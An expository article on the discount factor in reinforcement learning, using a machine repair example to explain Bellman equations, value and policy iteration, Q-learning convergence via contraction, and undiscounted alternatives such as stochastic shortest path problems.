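# The discount factor in reinforcement learning: why it makes algorithms converge, and what replaces it

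## Decision processes, policies and the Bellman equation

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program, called an agent, observes its situation, acts, receives a number called a reward, and then faces a new situation that depends partly on what it did. Its task is to maximize the total reward. Researchers have applied reinforcement learning to backgammon, chess, robots and the control of industrial processes.

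When a task never ends, the sum of its rewards has infinitely many terms. The usual remedy is the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. The agent multiplies each reward by γ once for each step until the reward arrives. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it comes one step later and about 0.35 if it comes ten steps later. Most proofs that reinforcement learning algorithms converge to the right answer require γ to be less than one. This raises the question of what can replace γ when nothing justifies discounting, and also whether γ is part of the agent's objective or only makes the mathematics work. Both questions require a few definitions.

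### A machine to run or repair

A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, and the rewards. "Markov", after the mathematician Andrey Markov, means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

Take a machine that is either good or worn at the start of each week. The owner can run it for the week or repair it.

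| State | Action | Reward | State in the next week |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | run | 1 | good with probability 0.8, worn with probability 0.2 |
| good | repair | 0 | good |
| worn | run | 0.5 | worn |
| worn | repair | 0 | good |

In one decision process, a worn machine earns half as much as a good one and never recovers by itself, and it earns nothing during a week of repair. Operations researchers have long taught decision processes with examples like this. Hillier and Lieberman begin with a machine that a manufacturer inspects every week and classifies into one of four conditions, from good as new to inoperable.

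The Markov restriction is strong because the state has to contain everything about the past that is relevant to the future, and the agent has to observe that state. In Georgia Tech's *Machine Repair Example*, the inspection at the end of each production period can be wrong, so the repair decision has to depend on the whole history of observations and earlier decisions. Vidyasagar (2023), in *A Tutorial Introduction to Reinforcement Learning*, classifies such problems separately as partially observable and assumes, as most of the theory does, that the agent can observe the state directly.

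### Policies, returns and values

A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of the actions, in each state. A deterministic policy gives a single action in each state. The machine has two states with two actions each, so it has four deterministic policies. With twenty such states, there would be more than a million. Once the owner chooses a policy, the process becomes a chain of states, each with an expected reward.

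The return is the sum of the discounted rewards from the present step onwards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward of the present step. (Some authors date that reward one step later, which changes the indices and little else.)

If no reward is larger than 1, the return G is at most 1 + γ + γ² + …. The first T terms of this series add up to (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), and γᵀ shrinks to zero as T grows, so the whole series sums to 1/(1 − γ). This upper bound on the return is 10 for γ = 0.9, 100 for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999. Assuming that rewards are at most 1 loses little generality, because a finite process has a largest reward and one can rescale. Mustafin, Sheng and Baumann (2025), for example, scale all rewards to lie between 0 and 1 in *Revisiting Value Iteration*. 1/(1 − γ) is also called the effective horizon, because it is roughly the number of steps that count. With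 γ = 0.9, the first ten steps carry about 65 per cent of the total weight.

The value of a state under a policy is the expected return for an agent that starts in that state and follows the policy from then on. The word "expected" is needed because the machine wears out by chance. For γ = 0.9 the four policies have these values:

| Policy | Value of good | Value of worn |
|---|---|---|
| Always run | 6.79 | 5.00 |
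| Run when good, repair when worn | 8.47 | 7.63 |
| Repair when good, run when worn | 0 | 5.00 |
| Always repair | 0 | 0 |

Running the good machine and repairing the worn one is the best policy in both columns. Vidyasagar notes that this is not obvious in advance, since the best policy could have depended on the starting state. But a finite discounted process always has a policy that is best from every state, and at least one such policy is deterministic. A policy that is best from every state is called optimal, and its values are the optimal values.

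The optimal policy can depend on γ. With γ = 0.5, a worn machine is worth 1.00 if its owner keeps running it and 0.91 if its owner repairs it, so always running becomes optimal. The optimal policy changes at γ = 5/9.

### The Bellman equation

Nobody has to simulate the machine to find these values. The return splits into the first reward and γ times the return from the next state onwards. Taking expectations on both sides gives the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman: the value of a state equals the expected reward now plus γ times the expected value of the next state. If π(s) is the action that the policy takes in state s, and p(s′ | s, a) the probability that action a leads from s to s′, then

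V(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′),

where the sum runs over all next states s′. There is one such equation for each state. For the policy that repairs only a worn machine they are

V(good) = 1 + 0.9 × [0.8 V(good) + 0.2 V(worn)]

V(worn) = 0 + 0.9 × V(good).

Substituting the second line into the first gives 0.118 × V(good) = 1, so V(good) is 8.47, as in the table. A computer can solve larger systems the same way, but the work grows with the cube of the number of states, so Vidyasagar recommends iterative methods.

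The optimal values satisfy an equation of the same form, with a maximum over the actions in place of the policy's choice:

V*(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) ].

For the worn machine, running gives 0.5 + 0.9 × 7.63 = 7.36 and repairing gives 0.9 × 8.47 = 7.63, so the maximum is 7.63, the optimal value of that state. Choosing an action that attains the maximum in each state gives an optimal policy, which is called greedy with respect to V*. Looking one step ahead is enough because the value of the next state already includes everything that comes after.

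The right-hand side of this equation makes sense for any table of numbers, whether or not some policy has those numbers as its values. The Bellman operator T is the map that takes a table V and returns the table TV with entries

(TV)(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ].

A fixed point of a map is an input that the map returns unchanged. The equation for the optimal values is V = TV, so solving it means finding a fixed point of T.

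The smallest possible case has one state, one action and a reward of 1 at every step, so T maps a number x to 1 + γx. With γ = 0.9 the only fixed point is 10, which is the ceiling 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 1, T maps x to x + 1 and has no fixed point. If the reward is 0 and γ = 1, T maps every number to itself, so every number is a fixed point. An undiscounted Bellman equation can therefore have no solution or infinitely many.

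### Computing the values and learning them

Value iteration, which Bellman introduced in the 1950s, starts from any table V and repeatedly replaces it with TV until the entries hardly change. It then returns the policy that is greedy for the last table. For the machine with γ = 0.9, starting from all zeros, the first three rounds give the good and the worn state the values 1 and 0.5, then 1.81 and 0.95, then 2.47 and 1.63. In the first two rounds, the better action for a worn machine is to run it. In the third, repairing it is better, with 1.63 against 1.36. The action changes because the table after k rounds from zero holds the best discounted reward obtainable in k weeks, and with only one or two weeks left, running a worn machine earns more than repairing it. The values after three rounds are still far from the optimal 8.47 and 7.63, but further rounds close the gap because of how γ affects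 the operator.

Howard (1960) introduced a different procedure, policy iteration. It solves the Bellman equation for the current policy, switches to the policy that is greedy for the resulting values, and repeats. If the owner starts by always running the machine, the values of the two states are 6.79 and 5.00. A one-step lookahead gives 0.9 × 6.79 = 6.11 for repairing the worn machine, which is more than 5.00, so the new policy repairs it. The values are now 8.47 and 7.63, and no other action improves on them in either state, so the procedure stops.

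Both procedures need the transition probabilities. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, dispenses with them and works from experience. The agent keeps an entry Q(s, a) for each pair of state and action, its estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Whenever it takes action a in state s, receives a reward r and arrives in s′, it changes that single entry:

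Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ].

The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards the new evidence. Suppose the entry for repairing a worn machine is 1 and the largest entry for a good machine is 2. The agent repairs the machine and earns 0, and the machine is then good. The new evidence is 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so with α = 0.5 the entry moves from 1 to 1.4.

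A table of state-action pairs is larger than a table of states, but it makes learning from observed transitions easier. Vidyasagar points out that the maximum is outside the expectation in the equation for V but inside it in the equation for Q. A single observed transition therefore gives an unbiased sample of the right-hand side for Q. With V, the agent would need the expectation for every action before it could take the maximum.

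### Tasks that end and tasks that continue

Episodic tasks, such as a game of chess or a walk through a maze, come to an end. Continuing tasks, such as regulating the temperature of a chemical plant or running a machine that the owner repairs whenever it wears out, have no natural last step. To fit both into one framework, theorists represent the end of an episode by a terminal state that leads only to itself and gives zero reward.

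If the task ends, the agent can often do without discounting. Suppose the owner never repairs the machine and scraps it as soon as it is worn. Each week of running earns a reward of 1, after which the machine survives with probability 0.8, so the expected total is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5. This undiscounted sum is finite even though the machine may last any number of weeks. Vidyasagar analyses a toy game of snakes and ladders with a reward of 5 for landing on the winning square and −2 for landing on the losing one. If the game stops there and gives the reward only once, the undiscounted total for a finished game is 5 or −2, however many throws it took.

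If the machine runs for ever, an owner who keeps running it once it is worn collects 0.5 a week from then on. An owner who repairs it has on average five productive weeks for every week of repair, and so averages 5/6 a week. The second owner is better off, but both totals are infinite, so the sum cannot rank them. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, therefore allow no comparison between infinite values. A few continuing tasks do have a finite total, such as 0 when the owner always repairs. In others the running total never settles, even towards infinity. For example, rewards that alternate between +1 and −1 give running totals of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on.

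Discounting removes all of this because it gives every return an upper bound. It can also represent the chance that the process ends. If an outside event stops the process with probability 1 − γ at every step, the agent collects a reward t steps ahead with probability γᵗ, so its expected undiscounted total equals the discounted return. Dewanto and Gallagher add that this interpretation may be inaccurate when the chance of stopping depends on the state or the action, as it would if owners scrapped worn machines more readily than good ones.

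Theorists can work without a discount factor below one in three ways. The first is to assume termination and study only problems in which every policy worth considering reaches the terminal state. This is an assumption about policies as well as the task, because an owner who repairs a good machine every week never reaches the terminal state of scrapping it.

They can average the rewards by dividing the running total by the number of weeks and letting that number grow, which gives 5/6 and 1/2 for the two owners. This long-run average, or gain, is unaffected by the rewards in any finite number of weeks, so a second quantity, the bias, is used to account for the start.

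Another way is to compare the running totals of the two reward streams date by date, which doesn't require an infinite sum. Starting from a worn machine, the owner who repairs it has expected totals of 0, 1, 1.8 and 2.64 after the first four weeks, while the owner who runs it as it is has 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. Repair is behind after one week, level after two and ahead at every later date.

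## How the discount factor makes the Bellman operator a contraction

Each sweep of value iteration applies the Bellman operator T, which multiplies every value it takes from the table by γ. The largest error in the new table is therefore at most γ times the largest error in the old one, so each sweep brings the table closer to the optimal values.

To make this precise one needs a distance between two tables. The usual choice is the sup norm, written ‖V − W‖: the largest absolute difference between the entries of V and W for the same state. A map is a contraction if it shrinks the distance between any two inputs by at least a fixed factor below one. For T that factor is γ:

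‖TV − TW‖ ≤ γ ‖V − W‖ for all tables V and W.

### The proof

Fix a state s. The entry (TV)(s) is the largest of several scores, one for each action, and so is (TW)(s). Let

f(a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) and g(a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) W(s′)

be the scores of action a under the two tables.

The two maxima differ by at most the largest difference between f(a) and g(a) for any one action. Suppose f has the larger maximum, attained at action a. The maximum of g is at least g(a), so the maxima differ by at most f(a) − g(a). For example, if two actions score 3 and 5 under V, and 4 and 2 under W, the maxima are 5 and 4, which differ by one, while the second action's scores differ by three. *Dynamic Programming* (2024) gives the simplest form of this step, for a choice between a fixed payoff c and an option whose value depends on the table: |max(c, x) − max(c, y)| ≤ |x − y|.

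The reward r(s, a) appears in both scores and cancels, which leaves

f(a) − g(a) = γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) [V(s′) − W(s′)].

The sum is an average of the differences between the tables, weighted by probabilities that add up to one. An average is never larger in absolute value than its largest term in absolute value, so this one is at most ‖V − W‖ in absolute value. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the same point in matrix terms: "averaging can never enlarge the biggest coordinate".

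Only the factor γ in front of the sum remains, so |(TV)(s) − (TW)(s)| is at most γ‖V − W‖ in every state. This includes the state where the difference is largest, so ‖TV − TW‖ ≤ γ‖V − W‖.

The operator for a fixed policy π uses the policy's action instead of maximizing over actions: (T_π V)(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′). It is also a contraction with factor γ, by the same proof without the step about maxima.

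No norm gives a contraction factor smaller than γ. Adding a constant c to every entry of V raises every action's score by γc, because the transition probabilities sum to one, so T(V + c) = TV + γc. A sweep therefore multiplies the distance between V and V + c by exactly γ in every norm.

Lloyd Shapley used the contraction argument in 1953 for two-player games that stop with positive probability after every move, where the chance of stopping has the same effect as a discount. In 1965 David Blackwell derived the contraction from two properties that are easy to check. The first is monotonicity, which means that raising entries of V never lowers an entry of TV. The second is that adding a constant c to every entry of V adds γc to every entry of TV, so T(V + c) = TV + γc. Since V ≤ W + ‖V − W‖ in every entry, these properties imply that TV ≤ TW + γ‖V − W‖. The same holds with V and W exchanged,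 so ‖TV − TW‖ ≤ γ‖V − W‖. Bertsekas (2022), in *Abstract Dynamic Programming*, credits Eric Denardo (1967) with the first general theory of decision problems whose operators are contractions.

### One solution, reached from any start

Banach's fixed-point theorem says that a contraction mapping a complete space into itself has exactly one fixed point, and that applying the map repeatedly from any starting point converges to it. A space is complete if every sequence whose members get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the space. Without completeness, a contraction may have no fixed point. For example, halving is a contraction on the numbers above 0 and up to 1, but, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out, its iterates approach 0, which is not in the set, so there is no fixed point. Tables with finitely many real entries form a complete space, so they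 avoid this problem.

The proof needs little more than a geometric series. Start from any table V₀, let Vₖ be the table after k sweeps, and let d be the distance between V₀ and V₁. The next change is at most γd, the one after that at most γ²d, and so on. From sweep k onwards, all the remaining changes together cannot exceed

γᵏd + γᵏ⁺¹d + γᵏ⁺²d + … = γᵏd / (1 − γ).

This shrinks to zero as k grows, so the tables converge to some limit V*. Another sweep leaves the limit unchanged, so TV* = V*. This fixed point is unique. If two fixed points were a distance D apart, a sweep would leave them D apart, but the contraction requires them to be at most γD apart afterward. Since γ < 1, D must be 0.

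Proving that V* holds the best values any policy can achieve also requires monotonicity. For any policy π, the operator T_π uses the action π chooses, while T uses the best one, so T_π V* is at most TV* = V* in every state. Because T_π is monotone, applying it repeatedly never raises any value, and by Banach's theorem the resulting tables converge to the values of π. So no policy does better than V* in any state. A policy that is greedy for V* achieves these values, because T_π V* = V* and the only fixed point of T_π is the policy's own table of values.

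### How many sweeps

Putting V* in place of W in the contraction inequality, and repeating the step k times, gives

‖Vₖ − V*‖ ≤ γᵏ ‖V₀ − V*‖.

Suppose that all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that value iteration starts from a table of zeros. The optimal values are at most 1/(1 − γ), and so is the initial error. To guarantee an error of 0.01 one needs γᵏ/(1 − γ) ≤ 0.01, or

k ≥ ln(100/(1 − γ)) / ln(1/γ).

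| γ | Effective horizon | Sweeps for an error of 0.01 | Sweeps for 1 per cent of the effective horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 66 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 917 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 11,508 | 4,603 |

The last column uses a target that grows with the values, because an error of 0.01 is a stricter requirement for a value of 1,000 than for a value of 10. In both columns, the number of sweeps grows at least in proportion to the effective horizon. When γ is close to one, ln(1/γ) is almost exactly 1 − γ, so each additional effective horizon of sweeps divides the guaranteed error by about 2.7. If the initial values are zero, the error bound after k sweeps is γᵏ/(1 − γ), which is also the largest discounted reward that can still arrive after the first k steps.

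The bound is exact for a process with one state, one action and a reward of 1. After k sweeps the estimated value is (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ), which is γᵏ/(1 − γ) below the true value, so value iteration needs all 11,508 sweeps on this process at γ = 0.999.

A programmer usually does not know the initial error and wants to judge from the tables themselves when to stop. By the triangle inequality, the distance from V to V* is at most the distance from V to TV plus the distance from TV to V*, and the latter is at most γ‖V − V*‖. Rearranging gives

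‖V − V*‖ ≤ ‖TV − V‖ / (1 − γ).

The distance from a table V to the optimum is at most the one-step change divided by 1 − γ, and the bound for the new table TV is γ times that. In the third sweep, the machine's table changes by at most 0.679, so with γ = 0.9 the remaining error is at most 9 × 0.679 = 6.11. The true error is 6.00. With γ = 0.999, a table that changes by only 0.01 in a sweep may still be 10 away from the optimum.

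Bertsekas shows that if a value table is within ε of V*, the policy that is greedy for it loses at most 2γε/(1 − γ) in any state, and gives a two-state example that reaches this bound. In the first state, the agent can either stay and receive a reward of −2γε, or move with zero reward to an absorbing state where all later rewards are zero. Both optimal values are zero. If the table overstates the first state's value by ε and understates the absorbing state's by ε, staying and moving look equally good, so a greedy policy can stay forever and receive −2γε at every step. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the loss is 1.98, almost two hundred times the error in the table.

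### Policy iteration

Policy iteration obeys the same rate bound. Let π have the values V^π and let π′ be the policy that is greedy for them. One step of the new policy followed by the old one is at least as good as the old policy, so T_π′ V^π = TV^π is nowhere below V^π. Monotonicity carries this through every further application of T_π′, and the limit, which is the table of values of π′, is nowhere below TV^π. The new policy's values therefore lie between TV^π and V*, and

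‖V^π′ − V*‖ ≤ ‖TV^π − V*‖ ≤ γ ‖V^π − V*‖.

In practice, policy iteration often does much better than the bound. Always running the machine gives a value 2.63 below the optimum in the worn state. The bound would allow a shortfall of 2.36 after one round, but the next policy is already optimal. With finitely many policies and exact arithmetic, policy iteration must stop at an optimal policy, since the values improve in every round until then. Bertsekas remarks that, judging by rate estimates alone, exact policy iteration has an advantage over value iteration only when the number of states is finite.

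Errors in the computation weaken the guarantee a good deal. If every policy evaluation is accurate to within δ and every greedy policy is chosen exactly, the policies end up within 2γδ/(1 − γ)² of the optimum. For γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, that is 198. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, every policy is within 100 of the optimum, so the bound rules out no policy at this accuracy.

### Why Q-learning settles down

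The Bellman operator for Q-learning's table outputs r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) for the pair (s, a). Because the maximum is now inside the average, the steps of the proof apply in reverse order, and the operator is again a contraction in the sup norm with factor γ.

A proof has to handle updates that come in whatever order the agent's experience does, and that each use a single sampled next state.

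The irregular order of updates does not prevent convergence because the operator contracts in the sup norm. In this norm, the tables within a distance c of the optimal table Q* form a box, where each entry can lie anywhere within c of its correct value regardless of the others. Without sampling, each update replaces one entry with the operator's output, which moves that entry to within γc of its correct value and leaves the rest unchanged. Once every entry has been updated, the whole table lies in a box γ times as wide. Bertsekas describes this mechanism for asynchronous value iteration, and credits John Tsitsiklis (1994) with originating one of the two main lines of proof for the version with sampling. That line of proof treats Q-learning as a noisy search for the fixed point of a sup-norm contraction.

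Sampling adds an error to each update, and the error averages zero because the sample is unbiased. Its size depends on the table's entries, but discounting keeps them bounded. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the entries start between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), every update keeps them in that range, because 1 + γ/(1 − γ) = 1/(1 − γ). The remaining step is to show that the errors do not accumulate.

A process with one state and one action shows how this works. Let the reward be +1 or −1 by the toss of a fair coin, so that the true value is 0. With γ = 0.9 the update is

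Q ← (1 − 0.1α) Q + α r.

Each update multiplies the entry's existing error by 1 − 0.1α, then adds fresh noise. If the step size α stays at 0.1, the standard deviation of the error settles at about 0.71, and if α stays at 0.01, it settles at about 0.22. Proofs of convergence therefore let the step sizes fall towards zero. They usually require the step sizes to add up to infinity, so that the updates can remove any starting error, and their squares to have a finite sum, which limits the total noise. With γ = 1 the update becomes Q ← Q + αr, so old errors never shrink. The entry is then α times the surplus of heads over tails, and after 10,000 tosses with α = 0.1 the standard deviation of its error is 10.

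Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026) observe in *O(1/n) Convergence Rate for RVI Q-Learning* that much of the theory of how fast Q-learning converges relies on this contraction.

The contraction guarantees convergence when a program stores the values in a table, but convergence can fail when a formula with fewer adjustable numbers replaces the table. Bertsekas gives an example with two states and no rewards, where state 1 leads to state 2 and state 2 leads to itself, so both correct values are zero. The program can only store value pairs of the form (r, 2r), and after each sweep it picks the such pair closest to the output by least squares. A sweep turns (r, 2r) into (2γr, 2γr), and with equal weights on both states, the best fit multiplies the original r by 1.2γ. For γ = 0.9 the multiplier is 1.08, so the stored values grow without limit from any nonzero r, even though the program could store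 the correct pair (0, 0). This happens because the fitting step can enlarge the sup norm by more than γ shrinks it.

### When the bound is loose

Value iteration on the machine needs 64 sweeps to bring both entries within 0.01 of the optimum, against the 66 that the bound guarantees. But the policy that is greedy for the table after two sweeps is already optimal. The errors show why:

| Sweeps | Error for good | Error for worn | Difference between the errors |
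|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.4746 | 7.6271 | 0.8475 |
| 1 | 7.4746 | 7.1271 | 0.3475 |
| 2 | 6.6646 | 6.6771 | 0.0125 |
| 3 | 6.0004 | 5.9981 | 0.0023 |
| 4 | 5.3999 | 5.4003 | 0.0004 |

Each sweep multiplies the errors by a factor close to 0.9. The difference between them shrinks much faster, by a factor of 0.18 per sweep from the second sweep on. Only this difference matters for choosing a policy, because an error that is the same in every state adds the same amount to the score of every action. The span seminorm generalizes this difference. It is the largest entry of a vector minus the smallest, so adding a constant to every entry does not change it.

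A stopping rule can use this. *Strong Polynomiality of the Value Iteration Algorithm for Computing Nearly Optimal Policies* (2020) analyses value iteration that stops once the span of the latest change is at most ε(1 − γ)/γ, when the greedy policy loses no more than ε. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this happens for the machine after five sweeps. The paper also shows that the span of the change in each sweep is at most the previous span multiplied by γ and a second factor, which is at most one. This bound improves on γ alone only when the second factor is below one.

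*On Value Iteration Convergence in Connected MDPs* (2024) proves a convergence rate strictly faster than γ, assuming a unique optimal policy under which every state can reach every other and the process does not run in a fixed cycle. Mustafin and colleagues also assume a unique optimal policy without fixed cycles, but they only require it to be unichain. This means there is a single set of states that the process never leaves once inside, and it keeps revisiting every state in that set. For n states, they show that n² sweeps reduce the span of the error by a factor of ιγ^(n²), where ι is below one and depends on the process.

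The span of the errors can shrink faster than γ alone would make it, because the starting state matters less and less as the sweeps go on. After n² sweeps, the error in each state is a weighted average of the initial errors, scaled by the discount, and each average puts at least some minimum weight on every state in the recurring set. That part is the same for all states, so it cancels when one state's error is subtracted from another's. This fails in a fixed cycle: if two states alternate, each sweep swaps their errors and multiplies them by γ, so the span shrinks only by a factor of γ per sweep.

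Mustafin and colleagues call their bound conservative, and their experiments support this. They ran value iteration on a constructed process with nine states and a random one with ten, at discount factors from 0.8 to 0.999. In both, the span shrank by a steady factor each sweep, and that factor was clearly below one even for the largest γ. This is consistent with the 11,508 sweeps of the one-state process, where the whole error is a constant and the span is zero from the start.

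### The same proof with γ = 1

With γ = 1 the step about maxima and the step about averages go through as before, and together they give

‖TV − TW‖ ≤ ‖V − W‖.

Without discounting, the operator is only nonexpansive, meaning it never increases the distance between two tables but need not reduce it. The rule about constants becomes T(V + c) = TV + c, so two tables that differ by a constant are as far apart after a sweep as before, however distance is measured. Therefore, unless the process can end, no norm makes the operator a contraction.

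Banach's theorem no longer applies at γ = 1, and each of its conclusions can fail. The machine's Bellman equation has no solution there, since the entries of a table that starts at zero end up growing by 5/6, the owner's average weekly reward, with every sweep. (The difference between the two entries does settle, also at 5/6, and average-reward methods use this.) Where a solution exists, it is not unique, because adding a constant to every entry gives another. Kar and colleagues note that this non-uniqueness persists in the average-reward version of the equation. Value iteration may also fail to find a solution when one exists. For example, if two states alternate and give no reward, each sweep swaps their entries, so the table (1, 0) becomes (0, 1), then (1, 0) again, and so on forever, although (0, 0) solves the equation.

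When γ = 1, the bound on the error after k sweeps also no longer shrinks as k grows, and the bound based on the change in one sweep requires dividing that change by 1 − γ, which is zero. A value table may be arbitrarily far from any solution even if a sweep barely changes it.

The Bellman operator is still monotone without discounting, because monotonicity does not depend on γ. But monotonicity alone supports a much weaker theory. In the models that Bertsekas calls noncontractive, the Bellman equation may have several solutions, value iteration may work from some starting tables but not others, and policy iteration may not work at all.

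The argument from constants needs the proviso about ending because a terminal state has value zero by definition, so a constant can't be added there. If the owner runs a good machine until it wears out and then scraps it, the undiscounted equation is V = 1 + 0.8V. Raising the old value by 1 raises the new one by only 0.8, because each week has a one-in-five chance of being the last. The map is therefore a contraction with factor 0.8, and the chance of the machine wearing out has the same effect as a discount.

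## Problems that end: proper policies and stochastic shortest paths

The scrapped machine needed no discount factor because each week had a one-in-five chance of being its last, but its owner had no decisions to make. In most tasks that can end, some choices lead towards the end and others let the agent loop indefinitely. Convergence without a discount then depends on which policies finish and how much the agent loses by never finishing.

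The standard model is the stochastic shortest path problem, an undiscounted decision process with a terminal state that the agent tries to reach at the least expected total cost. The literature on it works with costs, which are negative rewards, so the maximum in the Bellman operator becomes a minimum:

(TJ)(s) = minₐ [ c(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) J(s′) ].

Here c(s, a) is the expected cost of taking action a in state s, and J is a table of costs whose entry for the terminal state is 0.

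Eaton and Zadeh introduced what is now called the stochastic shortest path problem in 1962. They asked how a pursuer can intercept a randomly moving target in the least expected time, and they defined the state as the positions of both. Later authors called such problems "first passage" problems or "transient programming". Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis (1991) chose the present name, the fourth, in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*. *The Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (Guillot and Stauffer, 2017) lists applications including driving a vehicle over unfamiliar terrain and steering a flexible needle through human tissue.

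### Proper and improper policies

A policy is proper if it reaches the terminal state with probability one from every state, and improper otherwise. With finitely many states, a policy is proper exactly when, from every state, some chain of possible transitions leads to the terminal state. If there are n states besides the terminal one, the shortest such chain has at most n steps, so for some q > 0 the process ends within n steps with probability at least q, wherever it starts. The probability that it is still running after kn steps is then at most (1 − q)ᵏ, and its expected duration is at most n/q.

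Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis assume that at least one proper policy exists, and that every improper policy has infinite expected cost from at least one state. They also need the minimum in T to be attainable, which it always is when each state has finitely many actions.

On a road map, where nothing is random, the assumptions require that every town has a route to the destination and that every circuit has positive length. The first condition ensures that a proper policy exists. The second ensures that an improper policy, which sends a driver round some circuit for ever, has infinite cost. Single roads may have negative length, as in the ordinary shortest path problem, whereas earlier theory of undiscounted decision processes required all costs to have the same sign.

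Under these assumptions the Bellman equation J = TJ has exactly one solution, the table of optimal costs, and value iteration converges to it from any starting table. If policy iteration starts from a proper policy, every later policy is also proper, and with finitely many actions the algorithm stops at an optimal policy. The contraction argument gave the same conclusions for discounted problems, but it also guaranteed a rate of convergence, which is missing here.

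### When every policy is proper

If every policy eventually reaches the end, value iteration still converges at a geometric rate, as it does with discounting. For example, suppose a workshop has to use a machine until it breaks down for good. A good machine is always worn one week later. A worn machine breaks down within the week with probability 1/2 at full speed and 1/4 at half speed. The workshop's costs can be anything.

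T need not contract in the sup norm here. The entry for a good machine is this week's cost plus the whole entry for a worn machine, so an error of 8 in the worn entry reappears at full size in the good entry. The error shrinks over two sweeps, because a worn machine may break down. It shrinks in a single sweep when measured in a suitable weighted sup norm, which divides each entry by a positive weight before taking the largest.

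A suitable weight w(s) is the longest expected time to termination from state s under any policy. For a worn machine this is 4 weeks, at half speed, and for a good machine 5. The weights satisfy

1 + Σ p(s′ | s, a) w(s′) ≤ w(s) for every action a,

where the sum leaves out the terminal state. The left-hand side is the expected duration if the agent takes action a now and then does whatever lasts longest, and no policy lasts longer than w(s).

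Now let D be the weighted distance between two tables V and W, so that they differ by at most D·w(s′) in each state s′. As in the sup-norm proof, costs cancel and the step about minima goes through, so TV and TW differ in state s by at most

D Σ p(s′ | s, a) w(s′) ≤ D (w(s) − 1)

for some action a. Dividing by w(s) leaves D(1 − 1/w(s)). The operator therefore contracts with factor 1 − 1/w, where w is the largest of the weights.

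For the machine, the contraction factor is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. If the errors are 10 for a good machine and 8 for a worn one, both weighted errors are 2. After a sweep the errors are at most 8 and 6, so the weighted errors are at most 1.6 and 1.5. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis trace the contraction result to A. J. Hoffman, whose proof Veinott published in 1969.

### Discounting as random termination

Discounted problems are a special case of stochastic shortest path problems, because a discount factor γ has the same effect as a 1 − γ chance that the process ends after each action. The chance of ending scales each transition probability by γ, which turns the undiscounted Bellman operator into the discounted one.

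Every policy is now proper. From every state and under every policy, the expected time to termination is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). The weights are all equal, so the weighted sup norm is the ordinary one divided by a constant, and the contraction factor is

1 − 1/w = 1 − (1 − γ) = γ.

The effective horizon of a discounted problem is the expected lifetime of a process that may stop at any step. In an undiscounted problem where every policy is proper, the longest expected time to termination plays the same role.

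Tasks with a fixed number of steps N are also stochastic shortest path problems if the state includes the number of steps left. The largest weight is N and the contraction factor is 1 − 1/N. This factor understates how fast value iteration converges, since it is exact after N sweeps.

The equal chance of stopping after every action also affects how much computation a problem can require. Guillot and Stauffer report that, for a fixed discount factor, the number of operations policy iteration needs is at most polynomial in the numbers of states and actions. In undiscounted problems it can need exponentially many steps, and in 2017 nobody knew whether some other method could match the polynomial bound.

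### Convergence without a contraction

Once some policies are improper, T may fail to contract in any norm. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis give an example with one state besides the terminal one. The agent can stay where it is at a cost of 1 or leave at a cost of 2, so for a single number x

T(x) = min{1 + x, 2}.

Staying forever has infinite cost and the policy of leaving is proper, so the assumptions hold. But T adds 1 to every number below 1, so it leaves the distance between any two such numbers unchanged and is not a contraction.

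Value iteration nevertheless reaches the solution, x = 2. Starting from −10, it gives −9, then −8, and so on, until the twelfth sweep gives 2. Starting from −1,000, it needs 1,002 sweeps. Under a contraction the number of sweeps grows with the logarithm of the initial error, but here it grows in proportion to the error. If staying cost 0.01 instead of 1, reaching 2 from −10 would take 1,200 sweeps. In this example, estimates that are too high are corrected in a single sweep, even from a start of 100.

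The general proof uses the contraction of T_μ, the operator for one fixed policy μ, rather than of T. If μ is proper, it can be treated as the only policy in a problem. Every policy in that problem is then proper, so T_μ contracts in some weighted sup norm, and applying it repeatedly to any table converges to J_μ, the table of costs for μ.

We need the assumption about infinite costs to prove that a policy μ is proper if some table J satisfies T_μJ ≤ J in every state. Because T_μ is monotone, applying it to J k times gives a table no higher than J. Each entry of that table is the policy's expected cost over k steps plus the expected value of J in the state reached after them. The second term is bounded. If μ were improper, then by the assumption the first term would grow without limit from some state, and the sum would exceed J.

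Suppose J and J′ both solve the Bellman equation, and let μ be greedy for J and μ′ be greedy for J′. Then T_μJ = J, so the lemma shows that μ is proper, and J must be J_μ. In the same way, μ′ is proper and J′ is J_μ′. Since T minimizes over all actions, J = TJ ≤ T_μ′J. If we apply T_μ′ repeatedly, the right-hand side converges to J_μ′, so J ≤ J′. Swapping J and J′ gives J′ ≤ J, so there is at most one solution.

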